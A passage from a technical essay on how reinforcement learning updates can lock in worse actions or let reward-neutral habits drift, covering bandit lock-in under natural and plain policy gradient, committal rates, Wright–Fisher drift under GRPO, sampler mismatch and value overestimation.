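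The revised essay still says that reward serves to "reinforce computations which lead to it". This is too narrow, because accidental reinforcement also strengthens computations that don't help earn reward. If the AI happens to turn left before picking up a can, the button press strengthens its turning routine along with its lifting routine, although turning right would have worked just as well. Later presses keep strengthening the lifting routine, but they strengthen the habit of turning left only after some successes and weaken it whenever the AI turned right before succeeding.

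## How early luck can lock in a worse action

The habits described so far did not affect the reward. When one action earns more reward than another, the average policy-gradient update favours the better one, but a learner can still settle on the worse one because each update also changes which actions it samples next. If the learner happens to try the worse action first and strengthens it, it will sample that action more often and strengthen it further. It then samples the better action less often, so it has fewer chances to find out that this action earns more. This can end in lock-in, where the policy gives one action such a high probability that the learner stops sampling the others.

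Most of the theory of lock-in concerns bandits, the simplest reinforcement learning problems. The learner picks from a fixed set of actions (called arms), receives a reward and then faces the same choice again. Each action affects only the reward that immediately follows it, so the learner knows which action produced each reward.

### A two-armed bandit with a low baseline

Chung and colleagues studied a bandit in which one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. They set the baseline to −1, which gave the better arm an advantage of 2 and the worse arm an advantage of 1. Because both advantages were positive, every pull made the learner more likely to choose the same arm again. The rewards contained no noise, so the only luck was in which arm the learner pulled.

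They trained the learner with natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of how much it changes the weights. With two arms, this amounts to dividing the advantage by the probability of the pulled arm. If p is the probability of the better arm and α the step size, the logit for the better arm changes by

+2α / p after a pull of the better arm

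−α / (1 − p) after a pull of the worse arm

Weighted by how often each arm is pulled, these changes average +α, so the average update favours the better arm by the same amount however unlikely that arm has become. Even so, when Chung and colleagues ran the learner 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, it settled on the worse arm in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

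The average is misleading here because it depends on a rare event. When p is 0.001, 999 pulls in 1,000 move the logit by about −α, and one moves it by +2,000α. If the rare pull never happens in a run, the logit takes only small steps in the wrong direction, and each step makes the rare pull less likely.

In this bandit, a learner can keep pulling the worse arm forever because each pull makes the next one more likely. With a step size of 1 and even odds at the start, the learner pulls the worse arm first with probability 50%. As long as it has pulled only that arm, the probability then rises to 88%, 96%, 98.5%, 99.4% and so on. The product of these probabilities levels off at about 41%, which is the chance that the learner never pulls the better arm. If the probability instead stayed fixed at 90%, the product 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 … would shrink to zero, so the learner would eventually pull the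 better arm.

Chung and colleagues prove that this product stays above zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size. Each wrong pull moves the logit by at least a constant amount, so the chance of escape shrinks exponentially, and its sum over all later pulls is finite.

Plain policy gradient, by contrast, takes smaller steps as the policy becomes more deterministic. In the same example, its logit changes by only −αp after a wrong pull.

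| Wrong pulls in a row | Chance of the better arm next, natural gradient | Chance of the better arm next, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9% |

Chung and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient converges to the better of two arms with any baseline, but they note that in practice it could still stay near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was negative.

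### Equal variance, different outcomes

Baselines can reduce the variance of the updates, but Chung and colleagues showed that variance alone does not determine whether a learner locks in a worse action. In the two-armed bandit, the baseline with the least variance is 1 − p. Both possible updates then equal +α, so luck has no effect on them. Raising or lowering this baseline by the same amount produces the same variance.

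Suppose the amount is 1.5 and the learner almost always pulls the worse arm. With the lower baseline, pulling that arm moves the logit by about −0.5α, further towards the worse arm. With the higher baseline, the same pull moves it by about +2.5α, towards the better arm. Both steps are 1.5α away from the average of +α, so they contribute equally to the variance, but only the higher baseline moves the learner away from the worse arm.

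Their proofs are consistent with this. Lowering the baseline by more than 1 leaves some probability that the learner stays on the worse arm forever. With a change of less than 1 in either direction, the learner converges on the better arm. Raising the baseline by 1 or more guarantees only that the learner's probability of choosing the better arm will at some point exceed any given level below 1, and that probability may later fall again.

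With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can lead the policy to a worse arm. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the best arm at a probability of only about 0.6%. Some of the 15 runs with the minimum-variance baseline moved towards the arm worth 0.7, but all 15 reached the best arm when the baseline was 0.5 higher. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, which gives the second-best arm a positive advantage, so sampling that arm makes it more likely to be chosen again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives only the best arm a positive advantage, and they prove that it leads to the best arm with probability 1 despite its larger variance. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

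A more practical baseline is the policy's own average reward, which the group mean in GRPO estimates. With this baseline, all 15 runs also reached the best arm, although more slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges on the best action with probability 1, even when rewards are noisy, provided the step size shrinks suitably during training. The variance can still grow without limit. The baseline helps because a policy that nearly always picks one action has an average reward close to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and picking it again barely reinforces it. A lucky reward can still strengthen a bad action, but the shrinking step size keeps such setbacks from outweighing progress.

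Chung and colleagues found that the baseline also mattered in a task with many steps. They placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, with small prizes in the two neighbouring rooms and the largest in the far one. When they lowered the minimum-variance baseline by 1, agents using natural policy gradient got stuck on a policy that reached no prize within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agents kept exploring and earned more reward. The results for plain policy gradient were less clear, and in one experiment a higher baseline reduced the reward.

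### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this explanation into a general test. Imagine forcing a learner to sample the same action, a, at every step, and watching how quickly the probability of all other actions shrinks. The committal rate is the largest exponent c for which

tᶜ × (1 − πₜ(a))

stays bounded as the number of updates, t, grows. Here πₜ(a) is the probability of the action after t updates. A rate of 1 means that the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t. A rate of zero means that it does not shrink like any power of t, and an infinite rate means that it shrinks faster than every power.

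The critical committal rate is 1. Suppose the learner's chance of trying something else is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The probability of never doing so is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 …, which shrinks to zero, so the learner will eventually try another action. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product approaches one half, so the learner has a one-half chance of never trying anything else. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain of converging on the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

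They compared three methods, all using softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. Normalised policy gradient rescales every gradient to the same length. "Exact gradients" in the table means the learner knows the average update rather than estimating it from samples.

| Method | Committal rate | With exact gradients | With sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | Converges slowly, with a shortfall proportional to 1/t | Converges on the best action |
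| Natural policy gradient | Infinite | Converges exponentially fast | Can lock in a worse action |
| Normalised policy gradient | Infinite | Converges exponentially fast | Can lock in a worse action |

The two methods that are fastest with exact gradients are the ones that can fail with sampled actions. Mei and colleagues prove a general trade-off for learners that commit to the best action and at least one worse action at the same rate. Such a learner cannot be certain of reaching the best action and also have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. A baseline set between the best and second-best rewards avoids this trade-off by using information the learner does not normally have. A low committal rate is not enough by itself, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero but learns nothing.

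These proofs assume positive rewards without noise. Their conclusions still hold when the algorithm averages a fixed number of samples before each update. Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why practical methods such as PPO, which they regard as based on natural policy gradient, can give very different results when only the random seed changes. It would also explain why it helps to run training several times and keep the best result. If each run had a 22% chance of failing, as in the worst case above, the chance that three independent runs would all fail is about 1%.

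This remains a hypothesis for PPO because the analysis leaves out clipping. None of these theorems covers Adam either. Plain policy gradient recovers because its steps shrink as the policy nears certainty, and Adam's adaptive step sizes may partly undo that shrinking.

### Proofs that plain policy gradient recovers

Noisy rewards add another kind of luck, because a bad action can give a high reward on a given try. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that plain policy gradient still converges on the best action with probability 1 if its step size is constant and small enough. As the policy nears certainty about one action, the random part of the update shrinks along with the useful part, so noise does not overwhelm learning. An action's probability also cannot fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the learner samples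 every action infinitely often.

*Small steps no more* (2025) calculates that the permitted step size was at most about 0.00007 for a bandit with four actions. It then proves that this limit is unnecessary, because plain policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner eventually samples only action A. Each sample changes A's logit in proportion to the combined probability of the other actions. For the learner to stop sampling those actions, that probability would have to shrink so quickly that all the later changes to A's logit added up to a finite amount. But if every logit stays finite, every action keeps some minimum probability, so the learner must continue to sample all of them. The learner therefore cannot end up sampling only one action.

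The proof must also rule out a policy that alternates forever between two bad actions. The worse of the two earns less than the policy's average, so its logit tends to fall. For that action to displace the best one, its logit would have to grow without limit relative to the best action's, which a falling logit cannot do. The policy therefore keeps sampling the best action, and the same reasoning then rules out the worse actions one at a time, starting with the worst.

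A simulation in the same paper shows how long this can take. The four actions had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly approached the best action. With a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it at the end, and with a step size of 1,000, three were. The theorem guarantees that these runs will eventually recover, but it doesn't give a time by which they will.

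### What the proofs leave open for large networks

Both convergence proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward, so they don't apply to habits that have no effect on reward, which the next section covers. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) allows ties among the best actions if the step size is small enough, but its result covers only the combined probability of those actions, not how the policy divides it among them.

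Near-ties may matter more for lock-in, because one action really is worse. In an earlier paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore considers one best action, one that is slightly worse and many that are much worse. At first, the two good actions both earn more than the policy's average, so both gain probability. The more probable of the two is chosen more often, so its probability grows faster. By the time the poor actions have almost disappeared, the policy chooses the same good action nearly every time, and unless the step size is very small, chance largely decides which one. If it is the slightly worse one, the learner now faces a two-armed bandit from a terrible starting point, with nearly all the probability on the worse arm.

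Lattimore proves that a step size well above the square of the gap between the two good actions (0.0001 for a gap of 0.01) can keep the average loss per choice from shrinking, even over a very long run. The number of actions in his example has to grow slowly with the length of the run, so the result does not contradict the proofs of eventual recovery. He analysed a continuous-time approximation, but his simulations of the ordinary algorithm behaved the same way.

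A language model can open a response in many ways, and an opening that lowers accuracy by one percentage point could be a near-tie of this kind. Training might then favour the worse opening by chance for a long time, though a long enough run would correct the mistake.

These bandits use tabular policies, in which every action has its own logit. A neural network uses the same weights for many prompts and actions, so a lucky reward on one prompt can change what the model does on another. This could spread a mistake, but it could also help the model recover a better opening that has become rare on one kind of prompt, if the model still uses that opening on others. *Small steps no more* leaves both neural networks and problems with more than one step to future work. The failure results carry over more easily, because a bandit is a special case of the larger problem, and a method that can fail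 on bandits has no general guarantee.

Even when a learner is guaranteed to converge eventually, a training run that stops after a fixed number of updates may end long before it does. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that, in some problems, the minimum wait before much improvement is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. In their simulations with ten actions, runs in which the best action began with a probability of 2% or 3% spent long periods making almost no progress. Using the average reward as the baseline made these runs slower, even though this baseline prevents lock-in with natural policy gradient. The learner was nearly always choosing a poor action, and they suggest that the baseline then left too small an advantage when the learner did try the best one.

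The step size also affects how much reward the learner loses while learning. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies a sharp threshold for the step size in two-armed bandits, which depends on the gap between the arms' average rewards. Below the threshold, the total loss grows only logarithmically with time. Above it, the loss can grow as a power of time in some problems. A trainer usually doesn't know the gap, and a language model has many gaps of different sizes.

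Under GRPO, lock-in would probably look more like a standstill than the runaway growth in Chung and colleagues' example. Suppose the better of two openings has fallen to a probability of 1%. It appears in only about 8% of groups of eight responses, and in the other 92%, every response begins with the worse opening. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in those groups their effects on the probability of the worse opening roughly cancel. Training does not make the worse opening much more likely, but it provides no information about the better one until a group contains both.

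### Deceptive games

A learner can also settle on a poor policy because the task's rewards are misleading. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested agents on deceptive games, which are designed so that their rewards lead away from the best policy. They trained the agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned estimate of future reward as its baseline.

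One of the games, Invest, lets the agent hand points to three bankers, who each leave and later return with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, and the others return more but take longer. The best policy is to invest with all three as often as possible. All five trained agents instead invested only with the green banker, ran to a far corner on the right, waited there for the points and ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip delayed the next investment and had no effect on the number of points returned. Bontrager and colleagues compared this behavior to the rituals of Skinner's pigeons and assumed that each agent had once happened to be in its corner when the points arrived.

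They also noticed that the walk took about as long as the banker's absence. The corner may therefore have served as a kind of clock, helping the agent predict a payout that it would otherwise have had trouble linking to its investment. If so, the walk helped the agent learn even though it did nothing to earn the reward.

Unlike failures caused by bad luck, the failures in the games recur when training is repeated. In Chung and colleagues' bandit, most runs found the better arm, and another random seed would probably rescue a failed run. In Invest, the immediate loss of points discourages investing in every run, and the delay always makes the later gain hard to attribute to investing, so all five agents failed in the same way. Only the choice of corner varied between agents, and chance explains that choice better than it explains the rest of their behaviour.

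## How habits that do not affect reward drift

The recovery proofs in the previous section assume that no two actions earn the same average reward. Many of a language model's choices break this assumption. For example, a model can reach the right answer equally often whether it opens a proof with "Note that" or "Observe that". A behaviour that does not affect expected reward is called a neutral habit. Updates can still make a neutral habit more or less likely through sampling noise alone, which is called neutral drift.

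### A choice between two equal phrasings

Let p be the probability of "Note that" and 1 − p the probability of "Observe that", with a single logit controlling both. Whichever phrase the model uses, the advantage averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The plain policy-gradient update changes the logit by

α × advantage × (1 − p) after "Note that"

−α × advantage × p after "Observe that"

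Both changes average zero because the advantage does. To get the variance, square each change and weight it by how often it happens:

(αs)² × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = (αs)² × p(1 − p)

In the earlier coin-toss example, α was 0.1 and s was 0.5, so one update at p = 50% typically changes the logit by 0.025. Random changes partly cancel, so the typical total after n updates is √n times a single change. About 1,600 updates near 50% therefore move the logit by about 1, which changes the phrase's probability to roughly 73% or 27%.

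| Probability of the commoner phrase | Typical change in the logit per update | Updates for a typical movement of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 0.015 | 4,400 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 40,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.0016 | 400,000 |

Drift slows when the model almost always picks one phrase, because it seldom samples the rare phrase and sampling the common one hardly changes the logit. A habit that has drifted to 99% probability can look permanent for a whole training run.

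In principle, the "Note that" habit will keep alternating between rare and common. If rewards are bounded, the logit takes steps of limited size that average zero. A standard theorem on bounded-step martingales implies that the logit must either settle at a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. It cannot settle, because p(1 − p) is above zero at every finite logit, so the updates keep moving it. However, the average wait for the habit to return is infinite, and the learner spends most of a long run near one extreme or the other.

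### The Wright–Fisher model

Population geneticists describe a similar process with the Wright–Fisher model. Suppose a share p of N plants have red flowers and the rest have white, and colour has no effect on survival. Each year N new plants replace the old ones, and each copies the colour of a randomly chosen parent. The number of red plants is then like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The red share stays the same on average, and its yearly change has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With 100 plants and an even split, the share typically changes by 5 percentage points a year. With 10,000 plants, it changes by half a point.

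If the red share reaches 0% or 100%, no parents of the other colour are left to copy, and the population stays that way. Geneticists call this fixation. The average red share across populations never changes, and every population ends at one extreme, so the chance that red takes over equals its starting share. From an even split, fixation takes about 1.4N generations on average.

Natural policy gradient, which divides the advantage by the probability of the sampled option, gives the same variance formula. A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p moves by about α × advantage × (1 − p) after "Note that" and −α × advantage × p after "Observe that". The variance of the change in p is therefore (αs)² × p(1 − p), the same as in a Wright–Fisher population of 1/(αs)² plants, or 400 in the example. Smaller steps or less noisy rewards act like a larger population. Under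 plain policy gradient, the variance is (αs)² × p³(1 − p)³, which is far smaller when p is near 0 or 1.

### Selection, mutation and drift

The match with the Wright–Fisher model is only approximate, because it ignores the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, included that curve by expanding the change in probability to second order in the step size. They studied natural policy gradient with two actions and normally distributed rewards. If x is the probability of the first action and r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards, the average change per update is

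αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + ½α²(1 − 2x)m

and the variance is approximately α²x(1 − x)d. The positive quantities m and d depend on how noisy the rewards are and how far the baseline lies from their averages.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin name the terms after their counterparts in an equation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. The first is selection, which favours the action with the higher reward. The second is mutation, which pushes x towards 50%, just as a plant population keeps both colours if red plants sometimes have white offspring and vice versa. The variance corresponds to random genetic drift. Kimura assumes mutation separately, but here it follows from the learning algorithm.

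The mutation term comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If p is 10%, raising the logit by 1 takes p to 23%, while lowering it by 1 takes p only to 4%. Equal movements of the logit up and down therefore raise a small probability on average and lower a large one.

For a neutral habit, the selection term is zero. If the baseline also equals the average reward, m and d both equal s². The push towards 50% and the random drift then balance, so over a long run the learner spends equal time at every value of p. In the example, p would drift across much of its range within several hundred updates. Fabbricatore and Palyulin simulated two actions that both had an average reward of zero, starting from even odds. The spread of probabilities grew in proportion to time, as expected under pure drift.

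Their equations also show that a habit can drift almost as if it were neutral even when it slightly helps or harms. Suppose "Note that" raised the chance of a reward by one percentage point. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the learner would spend only about twice as much time near 100% as near 0%. With an advantage of ten points, it would spend about 3,000 times as much. With a smaller step size, the effect must be smaller for the habit to drift this way.

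Shrinking the step size during training also slows the drift. Fabbricatore and Palyulin derive a schedule in which the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. A neutral habit near even odds would then drift about as much in the first 100 updates as in the next 9,900, so early luck would have a lasting influence.

The approximation assumes small changes in the logit, so it is inaccurate when one phrase is almost always chosen. If "Note that" has a probability of 1%, a single use moves the logit by 5. A lucky use raises its probability to 60%, and an unlucky one cuts it to 0.007%. Each later use of "Observe that" moves the logit by only 0.05 in a random direction, so undoing the unlucky change typically takes around 10,000 updates. The logit does eventually return to its earlier value, because these steps do not shrink.

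In the pure Wright–Fisher model, a habit can become permanently fixed because the shares of its alternatives can reach exactly zero. Under both plain and natural policy gradient, a softmax policy keeps every probability above zero, so probabilities can stay far from where they started for a very long time but can still return. This holds only if the learner samples from its full policy and responds to each sample separately, and language-model training often violates both conditions.

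### Two correct solutions to one problem

A phrase such as "Note that" can appear in both right and wrong answers, whereas two complete solution methods may both always give the right answer while the model's other attempts fail. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analysed how training divides probability among correct solutions. They compared GRPO with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers.

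For STaR, they find that the logarithm of the ratio between two correct solutions, a and b, grows at the rate

(p_a − p_b) / ρ

where ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. If solution a has a probability of 30%, solution b has 20% and all other attempts fail, the rate is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. As the gap widens, it grows faster. A small accidental lead therefore turns into dominance, which they call "winner-takes-all".

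In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, the corresponding rate for GRPO is zero because all correct responses in a group have the same advantage. The ratio between the two solutions stays the same on average, but nothing restores it after a chance change. When they add the noise from sampling a finite batch, they obtain a Wright–Fisher equation, in which the mix of correct solutions drifts until one or a few dominate. They also analyse Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and find that it makes the probabilities of correct solutions more equal.

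They illustrated this by simulating 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct, rather than using a language model. The correct solutions formed three clusters, each representing a different strategy. A run counted as fixed once one solution had at least 75% of the probability and its strategy had at least 90%. Over five random seeds, STaR collapsed almost at once. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16 samples, and with batches of 64 no run fixed within the 5,000-step limit. In a Wright–Fisher model the time to fixation is proportional to population size, so the larger batches would have needed about 19,000 steps. The slowdown fits the theory, but the runs were too short to test whether fixation would have followed. The score they specify for GRPO also contains no sampled quantity, so it is unclear where the batch noise enters.

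*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) reaches a different conclusion about GRPO. It finds that under the plain gradient, the correct solution that starts with the highest probability wins, as under STaR. For example, the same two solutions might start at 30% and 20%, with wrong answers making up the other 50%. If correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, plain policy gradient raises the logit of solution a by 0.3α on average and that of solution b by 0.2α, because the model samples a more often. The paper also finds that natural policy gradient lacks this self-reinforcing effect. It divides each change by the solution's probability, so both logits rise by α and the ratio of their probabilities does not change.

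The contrast between STaR and GRPO therefore depends heavily on the type of gradient. The STaR formula comes from plain policy gradient, with the model imitating one sampled correct answer at a time. If the model instead fit a batch of its correct answers perfectly, it would copy their proportions exactly, and STaR would become a Wright–Fisher model with solutions in place of plants.

Solution a, the more common solution, gains probability because it never appears in a wrong answer, so every use of it earns more than the average reward as long as the model still makes mistakes. A phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong answers has no such advantage, because the updates that raise its probability balance those that lower it.

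Neither paper shows which description fits a large network. Rad and colleagues trained a language model to write code, but they report its accuracy, not which of several correct solutions remained after training.

### Why drift under GRPO needs mixed groups

GRPO learns nothing from a group of all-correct responses, so such a group causes no drift, even if the model wrote "Note that" seven times and "Observe that" once. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar recognise that the score is zero in this case, but the noise term in their equation is not, because it depends only on which solutions the model samples. Their equation therefore overstates drift on problems the model has mastered.

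For a habit unrelated to reward, the variance of the logit change from one GRPO group works out as

α² × p(1 − p) × q / G

where G is the group size and q is the proportion of groups with mixed rewards. The formula is simple because, in any mixed group, GRPO scales the advantages so that their squares add up to G. It has the same form as the two-phrase case, with q/G in place of s².

| Model's accuracy on the problem | Mixed groups of eight, perfect grader |
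|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

With a perfect grader, drift on a given problem fades as the model learns to solve it, but random grading errors keep the drift going. If the grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, the proportion of mixed groups rises from 8% to 39% when the model is 99% accurate. If rewards are decided by coin toss, 99% of groups are mixed regardless of the model's accuracy.

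Drift also depends on the group size, G. Rad and colleagues, who mainly study how unreliable a grader can be before training makes a model worse, point out that finite groups add randomness even if the grader never errs. They compare this randomness to genetic drift and calculate that the typical fluctuation is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, so going from eight responses per group to 32 would halve it. The formula above scales the same way but also includes q. Rad and colleagues assume that normalizing advantages only modestly changes the size of the noise, which is reasonable for problems of medium difficulty but not for ones that the model almost always solves.

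Trainers usually average many groups in each update, which further reduces drift in any habit that the prompts share. With 128 prompts and an unchanged step size, the typical fluctuation in such a habit is about one eleventh as large as with a single prompt.

### When the sampler gives drift a direction

These calculations assume that the model samples its responses from the same policy that training updates. The software that generates responses often changes the policy's probabilities before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the update ignores these changes, the average push on a neutral habit may no longer be zero.

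Suppose three equally good openings have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the sampler drops the last. It then chooses the other two 67% and 33% of the time. Adding the same positive constant, c, to every advantage would have no average effect under exact sampling. Under truncated sampling, it changes each logit by an average of αc times the difference between the sampler's probability and the policy's, or about +0.07αc, +0.03αc and −0.10αc. The common openings' logits rise and the rare one's falls, although all three openings earn the same reward. If c is negative, these changes reverse.

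*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a sampler favours likely tokens more than the policy does, a positive constant lowers policy entropy on average and a negative one raises it. A sampler that favours unlikely tokens, such as one with a temperature above 1, reverses both effects. The proof covers the first-order effect of a small plain gradient step.

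GRPO can add such a constant even though the advantages in a group sum to zero, because many implementations give every token equal weight, so longer responses count for more. Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, while a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. The average advantage per token is (50 − 150)/400 = −0.25. Long responses tend to fail more often, so the average is usually negative, which pushes entropy up under truncated sampling.

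Wang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model whose responses sometimes ran past the length limit. With truncated sampling, counting those responses as failures raised entropy, while leaving them out of the update lowered it. With exact sampling, the two choices gave indistinguishable results. The difference reversed at a temperature of 1.2, as the theory predicts.

In 100-step runs, removing the average advantage per token only delayed a runaway rise in entropy, because wrong answers tended to pass through points where the model was less certain and truncation discarded more probability. Updates that push the policy away from the sampler also flatten it, which makes truncation discard even more probability and the updates grow larger. A more complete correction calculates the policy's probabilities over only the tokens that the sampler could have chosen. After ten steps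 on a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on unseen problems by 8.8 percentage points over the uncorrected method, compared with 8.2 points for removing the average advantage alone. Neither correction made a difference under exact sampling.

Truncated sampling can also make a neutral habit permanent. Suppose the probability of "Note that" drifts to 96%, and the sampler keeps only the most likely openings whose probabilities total at least 95%. The model then never samples "Observe that", and GRPO's updates to the opening cancel, as described in the previous section. "Observe that" can return only if updates from other prompts, or from other parts of the response, raise its probability through shared weights.

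## Noisy rewards in agents that learn values

Policy-gradient learners store probabilities and adjust them directly. Value learners instead estimate how much reward each action brings, and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. After each try, they update the estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. In a bandit, the target is simply the reward. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 5 and a reward of 8 give a new estimate of 5.3. An error caused by luck shrinks by a tenth per try on average, so about seven tries halve it.

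The seven tries needed to halve an error take longer when the learner has underestimated an action than when it has overestimated one. Suppose an ε-greedy learner has two equally good actions. It picks the one with the higher estimate on 90% of trials and picks at random on the other 10%, so it chooses the favoured action 95% of the time and the other 5%. If lucky rewards have made it overestimate an action, it halves the error in seven or eight trials. If unlucky rewards have made it underestimate the action, halving the error takes about 140 trials, and without random choices it never happens.

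### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* describes the image as a cat that, after a bad experience with a hot stove, will not jump even on a cold one. Denrell and March argued that people and organizations can appear to dislike risk and novelty simply because they repeat what has worked.

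Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0 and lever B gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. A learner that makes no random choices starts with both value estimates at 0, uses a learning rate of α = 0.1 and tries B first.

| Rewards from B so far | Estimate of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | A, permanently |
| +1 | 0.1 | B again |
| +1, −1 | −0.01 | A, permanently |
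| +1, +1 | 0.19 | B again |

Half of such learners abandon B after one pull, and three quarters have abandoned it after two. Seven losses in a row bring any possible estimate below 0, so all of them abandon it eventually. If B's winning payoff were 3 instead of 1, B would be the better lever by one point per pull, but half of the learners would still abandon it after the first pull.

Random choices weaken the effect but don't remove it. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, analysed the same two levers with an ε-greedy learner that averages all its past rewards. They proved that if exploration fades to zero slowly enough, the probability of choosing the safe lever approaches 1. B's total payoff is a random walk that moves quickly while positive, because the learner keeps pulling B, and slowly while negative. It therefore spends most of its time negative.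 If exploration instead stays at 10%, a similar calculation puts B's estimate below zero about 81% of the time in the long run, rising to about 93% if exploration stays at 1%.

The bias also appears when a bad impression makes the learner sample less but not stop. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. On average, the extra draws shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17, but a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an estimate below the true mean. Denrell proves a similar result for the update rule above. With plain averages, the bias disappears as samples accumulate.

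Haupt and Narayanan show that two corrections can remove the preference for the safe lever. One gives more weight to rewards from unlikely choices, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise adaptation also helps, but makes a learner more likely to keep choosing options that really are bad.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

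Selective sampling makes the estimate of each action's value too low on average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves this for a broad class of bandit algorithms. The highest estimate, however, tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.54. It falls below 0 only when all ten do, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The average highest estimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

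The two biases can coexist because one affects the estimate of an action fixed in advance and the other affects the estimate of whichever action looks best. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net bias can be positive if the data determine both which action is reported and when sampling stops.

In a bandit, overrating the top action does little lasting damage, because the learner tries it again and finds out. The error matters more in tasks with several steps. Q-learning, the best-known value method, estimates the value of each action in each state and uses the target

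target = reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state

where γ, a number below 1, is the discount on later rewards. Building one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets a learner credit an early move before seeing the final outcome, but it also passes errors in later estimates back to that move.

Noise can produce high value estimates even in a chain of states where every reward is 0. If each state has ten actions that all lead to the next state, and each estimate has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate in the last state averages 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the average one state earlier is 2.92, which is 0.9 × 1.54 from the last state plus 1.54 from the noise in the earlier state's own estimates. The average is 4.17 one state before that, and it approaches 15.4 in a very long chain.

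Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in learners that store values in a neural network or similar system, whose imperfect generalization adds noise. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, and n actions have equal true values, one update overestimates by

γ × ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

on average. If one action is so much better that its range of error overlaps with no other, the bias is zero.

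Overestimation does not change the learner's choices if it raises every value equally, but it can cause failure when it hides the small differences in value that show which way the goal lies. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that in their worst case, with a goal worth 1, five actions and a 60-step path, learning would be expected to fail unless errors stayed below about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, one kind of learner failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or more. Another often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

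Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that random rewards can produce the same bias even when a table stores every value separately. His learner could place any of 170 one-dollar roulette bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents on average, or stop playing for $0. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, it valued each bet between $22.63 and $22.67.

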